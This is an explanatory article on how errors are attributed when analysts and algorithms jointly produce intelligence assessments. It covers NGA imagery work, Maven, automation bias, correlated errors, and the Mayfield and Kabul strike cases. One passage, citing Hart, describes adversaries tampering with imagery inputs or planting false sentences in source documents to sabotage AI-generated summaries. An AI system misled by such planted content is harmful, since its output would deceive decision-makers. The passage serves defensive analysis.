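# Attributing errors in mixed human and algorithmic intelligence analysis

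## How analysts and algorithms divide the work

Intelligence analysis turns collected information, such as photographs, intercepted messages and agents' reports, into judgements that a government or military command can act on. For most of its history, people did nearly all of this work. Algorithms now do a growing share, especially with satellite and drone imagery, where sensors deliver more pictures than any staff could look through. When a person and an algorithm both contribute to a wrong assessment, the mistake is a joint error. Attributing it means establishing what each contributed and who should answer for it. The US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 made this question pressing.

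Much of the public evidence about this kind of work comes from one agency, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets imagery for policymakers and the armed forces. NGA's capabilities guide (2025) defines its product, geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), as the exploitation and analysis of imagery and geospatial information to describe physical features and geographically located activities on Earth.

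### One image, from tasking to decision

US military doctrine, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Geospatial Intelligence in Joint Operations*, divides the intelligence process into six stages. Intelligence staff plan what to find out, collect the raw material, process it and draw information from it (called exploitation), analyse that information and write it up, pass the product to its users, and evaluate how well it served them. The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists the same stages for joint intelligence in general. Neither list specifies who or what does each job, so it helps to follow one example through the stages, an imagined satellite image of a military airfield.

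Collection managers first decide whether a satellite should photograph the airfield, on which day and with which sensor. Radar can produce an image at night and in almost any weather, while a panchromatic sensor produces something close to a detailed black-and-white photograph. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned software service that will continuously offer managers options, given the limits of the satellites, standing needs and sudden events. An error can therefore begin before any image exists. If the bombers left on Monday and the satellite passed on Tuesday, neither the analyst nor the detection software could have found them.

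Once the image arrives, computer vision models trained on large numbers of labelled pictures find objects in it and sort them into classes. Each find is called a detection, typically a box on the image with a class name and a confidence score. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director in 2025, explained the difficulty by comparing the task with face recognition at an airport passport gate. A face at the gate fills about 80 percent of the camera's view, while an object that NGA has to identify from space fills about 0.02 percent, and its owners are often trying to hide it. The software can also track objects over time and compare a new image with an established baseline to mark what has changed.

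The algorithm's output then directs the analyst's attention through a cue, which is a mark, box, score or ranking. For the airfield image, the cue could be a red box around a shape beside the runway, or just the image's place at the top of the morning's queue. NGA also sends alerts to collectors and other systems, so a cue may lead a satellite to image the site again.

The analyst decides what the marked shape is and what its presence means. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency* (June 2026), Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said that computer vision runs first and helps an analyst know which images to open, and that human expertise is then used to work out what they mean. The division was roughly the same in 2020, when an official said in C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial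 intelligence* that AI could count the aircraft on a runway but could not explain why the number had changed since the day before. How exact the identification must be depends on its use. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, notes that "tank" may be enough for general analysis, but targeting may depend on whether the tank is a T-72 or a T-90.

An analyst's conclusions go into a database as structured observations, which record the object or activity, its place and its time in a standard form. Trajectory Magazine's *NGA Seeks to Achieve Object Contextualization* reported that entering these records was mostly manual work, and NGA has since announced advances in automating the reporting. Errors in the database can spread because later analysts can rely on an entry without reopening the image behind it, and because NGA converts observations into labels for training its models. Suppose an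 analyst records a decoy, a dummy aircraft, as a bomber. The entry becomes part of the next analyst's baseline, and the label trains the next version of the model to identify decoys as bombers. If the model makes that mistake a year later, the analyst's error can look like the algorithm's.

The next step is fusion, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff define as combining information from multiple sources, and making sense of it, to form a complete assessment. For the airfield, this might mean comparing the image with intercepted radio traffic. Whitworth said that he looks for several overlapping sources before he trusts an identification. Overlap is a safeguard only to the extent that the sources are independent, so a second report that drew on the same database entry adds no confirmation.

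Someone then writes the assessment, and someone else acts on it, perhaps a cabinet member or an officer choosing targets. This can happen quickly. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Whitworth's account of an exercise in which one targeting cell, using NGA's Maven software, went from sensing to engagement in minutes, down from hours. Army leaders hope Maven will let a unit choose or dismiss a thousand targets in an hour, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. That would be 3.6 seconds per target if the unit handled them one at a time.

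Every data source, model, setting, analyst, reviewer and procedure on this path is a component of the analysis, meaning a part that could have been different. The activities on the path seldom happen strictly one after another. Under the joint doctrine, they may run at the same time, repeat, or be skipped.

### Misses, false alarms and automation bias

Ground truth is what was actually the case, as far as anyone can later establish it. For the airfield, it might be that six bombers and two decoys stood on the apron at ten in the morning. The image and the database are only evidence of it, and for many sites in hostile territory nobody ever learns the ground truth with certainty.

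A miss is a failure to report something that is there, such as a bomber hidden under camouflage netting. A false alarm is a report of something that is not there, such as a decoy recorded as a bomber. People and algorithms make both errors. Whether an output counts as a false alarm depends on the question it was supposed to answer, and that question can change without anyone saying so. Hart (2020), in *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems*, imagines a spectral sensor that highlights anything unusual on the ground. An analyst reports an anomaly, a commander orders a strike on it, and this happens repeatedly during a campaign until the people involved come to treat the anomaly detector as a threat detector. The sensor works as before, but its correct detection of a harmless anomaly now counts as a false alarm because its users interpret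 it as a threat.

Hart's scenario is hypothetical, but it shows a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. Errors of the second kind are easier to overlook. An analyst who accepts a box the software drew around a decoy has at least looked at the decoy, whereas one who skips the northern end of the airfield because the software drew no boxes there has also relied on the software, but may leave no trace of having done so. Experiments can measure how often people defer to software in this way, which is usually impossible from a single case file.

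### Four ways of sharing the work

Filtering saves the most labour. The software goes through every image, and the analyst opens only what it flags. A false alarm takes a little of the analyst's time, but a miss by the software is final because nobody looks at the remaining images. Hart warns that an adversary could exploit this by tampering with the input, so that an object the analyst would have caught unaided disappears from the data without the analyst's knowledge. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA who wants much wider use of computer vision, would nonetheless make machine-first detection the default and keep manual scanning for cases that justify it. In the arrangement Baker describes, the software only helps to choose the images, but in practice a ranking becomes a filter wherever the analyst stops reading. If a team gets through four hundred images in a day, nobody sees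 the image ranked nine hundredth.

Software can also provide a second opinion. The analyst examines the whole airfield and compares the results with the algorithm's marks, so either can catch what the other missed. Marks shown from the start influence where the analyst looks. If they appear only after a first look, a reviewer can later compare the analyst's unaided judgement with the final one. This arrangement is fairly close to what NGA's analysts once said they wanted, according to Susan Kalweit, then the agency's director of analysis, quoted by Lopez in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*. They welcomed help with change detection and object identification, as well as alternative hypotheses to test, but did not want a machine to tell them the meaning.

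In a third arrangement, the analyst works first and the algorithm checks the result, for instance by pointing out an aircraft missing from the count. An error then survives if the software makes the same error or if the analyst dismisses the warning. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plans a version of this for text. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would compare analysts' drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards. Such a check may flag a draft that fails to state its confidence, but it will not detect that the bombers described in the draft are decoys.

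Finally, a language model can summarise analysts' reports. If it works only from those reports, it cannot correct an image the analysts misread, but it can introduce new errors, such as shortening "two possible bombers" to "two bombers". Hart also raises the possibility that someone could sabotage a summary by planting false sentences in the source documents or swapping key words for their opposites, which would mislead readers who have no time to check the originals. Ellis said that AI would help draft key judgements, the main conclusions of an assessment, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

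Real workflows mix these forms. A single airfield image may pass through a filter, then go to an analyst who treats the algorithm's detection boxes as a second opinion, and end up as one line in a machine-written summary.

### What was in use in 2025 and 2026

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, is the best-documented system. NGA took over its imagery side in January 2023, and by 2025 Maven had more than 20,000 active users across more than 35 software tools, according to MeriTalk. Whitworth credited Maven with letting analysts go through 40 percent more imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. That figure doesn't measure how many of the extra images the analysts read correctly. NGA also says that Maven's improving models help it "meet or exceed" human performance in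 detection, but its public account includes no test results.

The NGA also buys analysis from commercial suppliers. In May 2026, an NGA official said that between 85 and 90 percent of the contracts awarded under Luno, the agency's programme for unclassified commercial analytics, use some form of AI (Defense Daily, *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA's Commercial Chief Says*). One Luno contract pays the satellite company Planet for automated detection of events at sea, such as transfers of cargo between ships (Defense Daily, *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For Maritime Domain Awareness*). When the agency buys detections, the supplier may hold the records that a later reviewer needs.

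Some intelligence products reach readers without any analyst involved. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that NGA now labels these products "machine-generated GEOINT". According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the label distinguishes automated exploitation from automated dissemination, so readers can tell whether a machine interpreted the image or only sent out the result. Defense One reports Ellis as saying that the CIA has used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that AI produced that report without human involvement.

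Pierson, by contrast, judges on facts up to January 2026 that US intelligence and defence organisations still interpret imagery mostly by hand and confine much of their computer vision to pilots and demonstrations. Pierson is arguing for faster adoption and has reason to stress the gap, just as serving officials have reason to stress the progress. The two accounts are compatible if automatic detection is routine in some offices and absent in others. An agency's general description of its practice is therefore a poor guide to any one case, and a reviewer needs evidence about the particular image to determine whether the analyst saw the whole airfield or only the flagged corner.

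### Three separate questions

Suppose a commander strikes the airfield and destroys a decoy. Two years earlier, an analyst had entered that decoy as a bomber, and the entry became a training label. This spring the model identified the decoy as a bomber, the current analyst accepted the identification because it matched the database, and a supervisor with forty reports to approve signed the assessment.

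The error entered with the old database entry, which neither the model nor today's analyst wrote. Nobody caught it because the model's box and the database looked like separate sources but were the same one, and because the supervisor had no time to check. Who is answerable depends on duties and authority as well as causes, and may include people who never saw the image, such as whoever allowed unchecked observations to become training labels.

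People confuse these questions in two ways. The rules for US intelligence agencies settle part of the third question in advance. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, provides that personnel remain responsible and accountable for analysis and decisions that draw on AI, and that they must be able to challenge and reject its output. Because this rule applies to every case, it doesn't show where the error entered in a particular one, and an investigator who starts from it will find a human at fault every time. The opposite mistake is to trace the error to the model and stop there, as if software could be held accountable. The 2020 framework's presenters had already ruled this out for briefings, where an intelligence officer cannot answer a policymaker who asks "How do we know that?" by saying that the algorithm points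 that way.

Who will be blamed for an error helps determine how closely anyone checks the algorithm's output. Pierson observes that analysts are personally accountable for their judgements, and that their organisations fall back on manual review when they lack clear doctrine on machine confidence and error.

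## Why a joint error is hard to split

The obvious way to divide errors between an analyst and an algorithm is to find where in the process each missed target was lost and attribute the miss to whichever of them was handling it. This is worth doing, but the totals mean little without a comparison, which the reviewer has to choose. A hypothetical search for missile launchers shows how much depends on that choice.

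### Nineteen missed launchers

An agency cuts a large satellite image into 10,000 tiles, 100 of which hold a launcher. A detector filters the tiles, and the analyst sees only those it flags. It flags 90 of the 100 launchers, and the analyst accepts 81 of those. Of the 19 missed launchers, the analyst never saw 10 and rejected the other 9.

A simple tally attributes ten misses to the detector and nine to the analyst. But suppose that this analyst, searching all 10,000 tiles without software, would find 80 launchers. If the two make independent errors, so that a launcher the detector misses is no harder than any other for a person to spot, those 80 include 72 of the 90 launchers the detector flagged and 8 of the 10 it missed. With the detector's help, the analyst found 81 of the 90 flagged launchers. Adding the detector therefore gained nine launchers among the flagged tiles and lost eight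 that the analyst would have found in the rest, so the mixed system misses one fewer than the analyst alone.

An official deciding whether to keep the detector will rightly care about the net gain of one. If one of the eight lost launchers later fires a missile, an investigator will correctly conclude from the same figures that the filter hid it from someone who would have seen it.

The reviewer can make other comparisons by replacing a component's actual behaviour with a standard, called its reference behaviour.

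| What the reviewer changes | Launchers missed | Difference from 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | none |
| Remove the detector, so the analyst searches every tile | 20 | 1 more |
| Let the detector flag every launcher, with the analyst still accepting 90 percent | 10 | 9 fewer |
| Let the analyst accept every flagged launcher, with the detector unchanged | 10 | 9 fewer |
| Make both improvements | 0 | 19 fewer |

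Improving either the detector or the analyst alone removes nine misses, but improving both removes nineteen. The extra miss is a launcher that the detector failed to flag and that the analyst would have rejected anyway. With only a better detector, the analyst would still have rejected it, and even a better analyst could not have caught it without seeing it. This miss is an interaction between the two failures, so it cannot be attributed to either component alone. The simple tally counted it as a detector error only because the detector came first.

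Perfection is also a harsh standard. If a competent colleague would have accepted 84 of the 90 flagged launchers, the analyst missed three more than the colleague would have, and the other six misses reflect the difficulty of the images. The table also leaves out false alarms. An analyst who accepted every flag would miss no flagged launcher, but would report a launcher in every empty tile that the detector had flagged by mistake.

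### Both failures necessary, or either sufficient

When a detector filters tiles for an analyst, a false alarm gets through only if the detector flags an empty tile and the analyst accepts it. A miss takes only one failure, since the target is lost if either the detector fails to flag its tile or the analyst rejects the flag.

A fingerprint case shows why blame is hard to divide when an error required both a computer search and human judgement. In 2004 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield as the source of a print from the Madrid train bombings. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2006), the internal watchdog of the US Department of Justice, reconstructed the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*. A computer search of the FBI's database produced Mayfield's print as one of several candidates, an examiner declared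 it a match, and two colleagues agreed. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody before the FBI withdrew the identification, and the FBI later apologised for the error.

The examiners would probably never have looked at Mayfield's print without the search, and he would have remained one name on a list if the examiner had not made a mistake. Since the error depended on both, it makes little sense to ask what percentage belongs to the search. The inspector general's office also found that the search system had performed exactly as intended, which shows that a component can be necessary to an error without malfunctioning.

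When either failure alone is enough to cause a miss, each side has an excuse. Suppose the detector fails to flag a launcher that the analyst would have rejected anyway. The detector's supplier can say that the analyst would have missed it, and the analyst can say that it never appeared on the screen. A reviewer who asks whether correcting each component alone would have prevented the miss will find that neither correction would have, even though the system failed.

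In *Audita*, a proposal for auditing teams of AI agents and robots, Du and Chen (2026) argue that naming a single culprit misrepresents both joint errors and omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt. Their method gives each party a degree of responsibility between zero and one, and the degrees need not add up to one. In tests on pipelines of AI agents solving mathematics problems, its error in assigning responsibility was roughly a third of the standard baseline's. However, the method confirms a cause by re-running the recorded steps without it, which nobody can do with a human analyst.

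### The algorithm selects the analyst's cases

The analyst in the example finds 80 percent of launchers when searching alone and accepts 90 percent of those the detector flags, but the two rates come from different mixes of tiles. Suppose the detector also flags 210 empty tiles. Launchers then make up 30 percent of what the analyst sees, instead of 1 percent of the full set, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants checked whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed 25 percent of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50 percent when a tenth were.

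A detector setting can therefore cause what looks like an analyst's error. If engineers loosen the detector to catch five more launchers, and it now flags 2,000 empty tiles, launchers fall below 5 percent of the analyst's queue. The analyst may then start to reject real launchers. Those rejections would count as human misses in a tally, even though a software change caused them.

The algorithm also determines how difficult the cases are. Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match when the score passes a threshold. The match is false if the photographs show different people. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the remaining ones show people who look more alike, at least by the software's measure. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the person who checks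 the result.

The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of comparable accuracy on passport-style photographs of nearly 2,100 people, picked out pairs of different people that scored as highly similar, and sorted these false matches into three bands. Pairs in the lowest band would pass a threshold that allows one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but fail one that allows one in 10,000. Pairs in the highest band would pass at one in 100,000 and fail at one in a million. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged twelve pairs from a single algorithm, three false matches from each band and three genuine matches.

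The volunteers accepted 8.5 percent of the false matches in the lowest band and 21 percent in the highest. In the highest band, they accepted significantly more false matches from two of the algorithms than from the other two. The study's figures for sensitivity and bias imply rates of about 17 percent for the two better algorithms and 29 percent for the worst. If an agency swapped one algorithm for an equally accurate one, the same reviewers could therefore make many more errors.

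The volunteers saw no score or verdict from the software, so deference to a machine cannot explain the difference. The exact rates are less certain, because each algorithm supplied only three false matches per band and Edakoth and colleagues deliberately chose very high-scoring ones. The results also don't show that a strict threshold is a mistake. Making the threshold a hundred times stricter sends reviewers roughly a hundredth as many false matches, so the combined system can improve even as the reviewers' own measured accuracy falls.

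Fingerprint searches select cases in a similar way. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General explained that a search of a huge database returns the closest non-matches as well as the true source, if the database holds it. Those non-matches are the prints most likely to confuse an examiner. One expert told the office that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and that all but one involved candidates from computer searches. His account is consistent with the office's explanation, but it is one person's recollection and includes no count of the searches that went well.

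Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more false matches than their volunteers did, but experience alone may not be enough. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on the lists of similar faces that a passport fraud system produced. Participants made errors in more than half of their searches for adults, and passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students.

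### Errors with a common source

The figure of eight launchers lost to the filter assumes that the analyst and the detector err independently. But they look at the same image, and haze or camouflage can mislead both. A model trained on analysts' labels may also repeat their mistakes, as with the decoy labelled as a bomber.

On other tasks, researchers have found little to moderate overlap between human and model errors. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) had 136 members of the public and four AI models judge whether photographs of dented cars, spoiled food and similar legal evidence were real or AI-generated. Human and model errors were largely uncorrelated, while the four models' errors were strongly correlated. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a milder contrast, with a correlation of 0.41 between panels of three people and a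 model and 0.60 between two models. The panels and one of the models had similar accuracy, at 62.5 and 65.3 percent, but on 12.7 percent of all items the panels were right and that model was wrong.

Even a modest correlation between the detector's and the analyst's errors changes the launcher example. The detector misses 10 percent of launchers, and the analyst, working alone, misses 20 percent. If their errors are independent, both miss the same launcher 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent of the time. A correlation of *r* adds 0.12*r* to that probability, where 0.12 is the product of the standard deviations, 0.3 and 0.4. At *r* = 0.3, both miss 5.6 launchers in 100, so the analyst alone would find only about four of the ten that the detector missed. At *r* = 0.41, the analyst would find about three. The overall comparison is still 81 launchers against 80, but the number lost because of the filter falls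 from eight to about four or three.

It is hard to make a model err differently from people just by asking it to. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), the errors in human and language-model forecasts were positively correlated, and the correlation was strong on one set of questions. Prompting the model to correct for human mistakes, argue against the consensus or rely on different information left the correlation positive in all but one case.

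How much people's errors overlap depends partly on what they share. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) examined this in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, using data from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events. Some forecasters shared a method because they had received the same randomly assigned training. Others shared an information channel because they were on the same team and could see one another's forecasts. Hard questions make everyone err together, so Beaumaster and Schrater first adjusted for each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy.

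Pairs of forecasters with the same training were wrong together no more often than pairs with different training, a ratio of 1.00. Among 1,894 forecasters in 281 teams, pairs from the same team were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams in the same year, and groups of three teammates 1.21 times as often. The team result is only an association, because people may not have joined teams at random and like-minded forecasters could have ended up together. It does suggest that when two assessments agree, a reviewer should first ask what both analysts had read, and then where they trained.

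Difficulty can have a much larger effect than teams. In a set of 10,000 images that Beaumaster and Schrater also analysed, three human labellers were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors had been independent. Running a model several times is a weak check for a similar reason. When language models had to infer which convention other players were using in a card game, the error rate fell from 32 percent for the weakest model to 11 percent for the strongest. The chance that three copies of the same model were all wrong fell only from 16 to 9 percent. If their errors had been independent, it would have fallen from 3.4 to 0.15 percent.

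The FBI's checks on the Mayfield identification had the same weakness. An outside panel of experts concluded that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the second and third examiners' work. The agreement of all three was therefore weaker confirmation than three independent opinions would have been.

Shared errors make a second opinion less useful but reduce the number of targets missed when the algorithm is used as a filter. Beaumaster and Schrater consider two judgements that are each wrong 20 percent of the time. When the algorithm gives a second opinion, a target escapes only if both miss it, which happens 4 percent of the time if their errors are independent and 20 percent if they coincide completely. When the algorithm acts as a filter, a target escapes if either misses it, which happens 36 percent of the time with independent errors and 20 percent with complete overlap.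 Overlap also makes those misses harder to attribute, because when it is complete, repairing one component alone would recover nothing. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016), which tested searches of satellite photographs, likewise notes that highlighting is unlikely to help if the model misses the same targets as the people using it.

### The missing first opinion

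To find out how a cue affected an analyst's judgement, a reviewer needs to know what the analyst thought before seeing it. Often nobody recorded this. In a filter, the analyst may open a tile with the box already on it and never form an unaided opinion.

The Mayfield investigators had a record of the first examiner's judgement from before he saw the suggested match, because the search data happened to preserve it. He had to mark features of the Madrid print to run the computer search, and he marked seven. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them, each time bringing the Madrid print closer to Mayfield's. The FBI later found the man who had left the print, and comparison with his fingerprints showed that four of the five original markings had been right.

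For most other features, investigators had nothing comparable. FBI rules did not require examiners to document their analysis before comparing prints, or to record the differences they noticed and how they explained them. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had to rely on the memories of participants who by then knew they had made a mistake.

If an analyst wrongly accepts a software detection and gave no opinion before seeing it, the error has at least two possible explanations. The analyst may have misread the image tile and would have done so without any software, or may have doubted that the tile showed a launcher but deferred to the box the software drew. Experiments on automation bias cannot establish which explanation is right in a single case.

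Complete logs would help, but perhaps less than an investigator would hope. Du and Chen cite a test in which automated methods analyzed the logs of failed teams of AI agents and tried to identify which agent and which step caused the failure. The best methods found the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time.

### Late and partial ground truth

The launcher example specifies 100 launchers, but the agency would not know that total. It learns what was in a tile when someone acts on the report, for instance by sending a drone or ordering a strike. It will discover some false alarms this way, but few of the 19 misses, because people seldom go back to tiles they rejected or never opened.

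Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank that learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) explains that in bail decisions, courts can observe whether defendants reoffend or fail to appear only among those they release. The missing outcomes are hard to estimate from the observed ones because, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, the person making the selection may have information that is not on record. An analyst might reject a tile because of a farm they remember from another assignment, and a reviewer who knows only the image cannot tell that tile from one the analyst rejected carelessly.

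Inquiries also introduce selection bias, because they usually follow a disaster. Suppose analysts approve a detector's boxes after a two-second glance, and the box is right 99 times out of 100. Investigators examining the hundredth case find the two-second glance and may take it for the cause. They have no record of the 99 cases in which the same glance did no harm, and they may not learn that everyone in the office worked that way.

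When people supply the ground truth, their errors can be counted as the machine's. *SaRNet* (2021) is a dataset of satellite images for search and rescue, which more than 500 volunteers helped to label. Some of the model's recorded "false positives" were correct detections of objects that the volunteers had missed.

Delay makes attribution harder even for the people who made the decisions. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people playing a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players had five aircraft to deploy over up to seven rounds, and the effect of an early choice might become clear only later. After poor results, players often failed to identify the decisions responsible. They tended to blame one of the advisers and then change parts of their strategy that had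 little to do with the failure. The sample was small and included only video-game players, but their games lasted minutes, whereas an intelligence error may take years to surface.

In the Mayfield case, investigators eventually had the true source's prints and could check the mistaken identification against them feature by feature. The inspector general's office said that this information is often unavailable after a mistaken identification.

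### Secrecy

An agency that investigates its own error has a stake in the findings, so outside checks are valuable, but their value depends on how much access the reviewers get. Two groups examined the Mayfield error with very different access. The FBI convened a panel of seven outside experts within weeks. They met for two days, took many of the facts as given, and could not leave with the fingerprint images. Their reports were very general and discussed no specific features of the prints.

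The panel concentrated on the examiners' failure to follow procedure and on the influence of the computer match, and did not list the unusual similarity between the two men's prints as a primary cause. The inspector general's office put that similarity first in its list of major causes. The office had more time, documents and witnesses than the panel, and enlarged charts of both men's fingerprints. With better access, its investigators could see how hard the comparison had been, as well as what the examiners had done wrong. The office itself attributed the different conclusions mainly to having more time and information.

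Intelligence agencies have stronger reasons to withhold evidence than a fingerprint laboratory. Releasing the launcher tiles could show an adversary how much detail a satellite captures, and releasing the detector's misses would show which launchers it fails to find. A commercial supplier may also treat its detector's settings as trade secrets. An outsider may therefore know little more than that a person approved the assessment. People without the evidence still assign blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found across four studies that people hold a person more responsible for a shared mistake when the partner is an AI than when it is another human.

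## Stating the error and checking the shared data

A review begins with the statement that turned out to be false. The reviewer copies it word for word, notes its author, date and recipients, and records the ground truth for the same place and time. The description of the error has to be specific enough to trace to a component, such as "The assessment reported eight bombers on the apron at ten in the morning, when there were six bombers and two decoys" rather than "The intelligence was bad."

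### Three false statements about one car

A single disaster can involve several false statements with different causes. On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, a strike cell in Qatar had wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, as a potential threat and followed his car through the city. The published findings attribute the error to how people interpreted video and other intelligence and mention no algorithm, so the case illustrates only human error.

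Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike for the Secretary of Defense. His full report is secret, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises it ("CIVCAS" stands for civilian casualties). His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom were directly involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on earlier reviews.

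The strike team judged that the car, its contents and its driver posed an imminent threat to US forces at Kabul airport. They posed none, so this was a false alarm. The team also misjudged who was in the target area, which was a miss. CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, whom nobody noticed in real time. The next day, a general told reporters that the strike had hit "a vehicle known to be an imminent ISIS-K threat", according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021). ISIS-K is the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. Roll Call (2021) reported that the Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September.

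Each statement of error needs its own inquiry. The false alarm developed over eight hours of surveillance, while the child appeared on the video only minutes before the launch. The false public statement came after the strike. According to the department, hurried initial reviews during that period failed to assess all the facts accurately. The public statement also presented an assessment as knowledge. A reviewer who recorded only that the strike killed the wrong people might find one of these causes and stop looking.

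### Wrong and unreasonable

The reviewer then asks whether the assessment was also unreasonable given the information available at the time. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis separated two meanings of "intelligence failure". An estimate can fail to match what people later learn, or it can fall short of what good analysis would have produced from the evidence at hand. Before the 2003 invasion, US agencies judged that Iraq had active programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The judgement was false, but Jervis considered it more plausible than the alternatives on the evidence of the time. He thought better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion.

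An error is stronger evidence of careless analysis when the analyst claimed to be more certain. On the scale US agencies use, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, so an office that uses the word accurately will be wrong in 20 to 45 percent of such judgements. "Almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Suppose careful analysts are wrong in 3 percent of their "almost certain" judgements and careless analysts in 15 percent. One such error then multiplies the odds that the analyst was careless by five. If the error rates for "likely" judgements are 30 and 40 percent, one error multiplies the odds by only about 1.3.

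The reviewer should therefore preserve the original expression of probability. A detector's confidence score is not a substitute, because a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of a bomber only if tests have shown that detections with that score are correct 90 percent of the time.

Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), a study of why intelligence failures recur, that the most serious mistakes in the best-known failures usually came from the decision-makers who used the intelligence, and less often from those who collected or analysed it. A reviewer should therefore check whether the assessment was wrong or whether a commander ignored a correct one. Betts also pointed out that a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which make people less responsive to the next warning. A miss alone therefore does not prove that someone set the warning threshold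 badly.

### Reviewing a case when the outcome is known

Reviewers find it hard to judge what was reasonable because they already know what happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read about events with several possible outcomes, and he told some of them which outcome had occurred. Those participants rated that outcome as more likely, even when what he told them was false, and changed their minds about which facts were relevant. They were largely unaware of this influence, and overestimated what they would have known without the answer and what other people had known.

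A related effect distorts judgements of a decision's quality. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles that included all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. The students rated the same decision as better thought out when it ended well, even though those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

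In the Kabul case, a child was visible in footage of a strike that killed seven, but that doesn't establish that a competent analyst would have noticed. Reviewers looking for a child had a much easier task than the strike team, who did not expect to see one. The strike team also had only hours, whereas Said told reporters, "I had the luxury of time to review that data over weeks," according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*.

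A fairer test would mix the footage with footage from uneventful surveillance and show it to analysts who do not know how the case ended, giving them as much time as the original analysts had. If most of them see the child, the miss was probably avoidable. If hardly any do, the reviewer should look instead at how much time the procedure allowed and how many people were watching. For a famous strike, it may be impossible to find qualified analysts who do not recognise the case.

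### The written standard for US analysis

A reviewer of US intelligence can also compare the assessment with a published standard. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually cited as ICD 203, calls for accurate judgements "based on the information available and known information gaps". It tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. ODNI says it first set the standards in 2007 and most recently approved them in June 2023. Amendments since 2015 have added annual training and changed how analysts' complaints are handled.

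Several of the directive's requirements help distinguish bad luck from bad analysis. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether it is still current. They should separate the information from their assumptions and judgements, explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong, and assess plausible alternatives. For the airfield, a reviewer would check that the assessment gave the date of the database entry and distinguished the eight aircraft-shaped objects in the image from the conclusion that they were bombers. The assessment should also have considered decoys.

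An analyst can follow these rules and still reach a wrong answer. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) cites earlier work by Welton Chang that distinguishes adherence to such standards from analytic performance. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, warns that following the standards can become performative. An analyst may list an alternative to satisfy the rule without seriously considering it.

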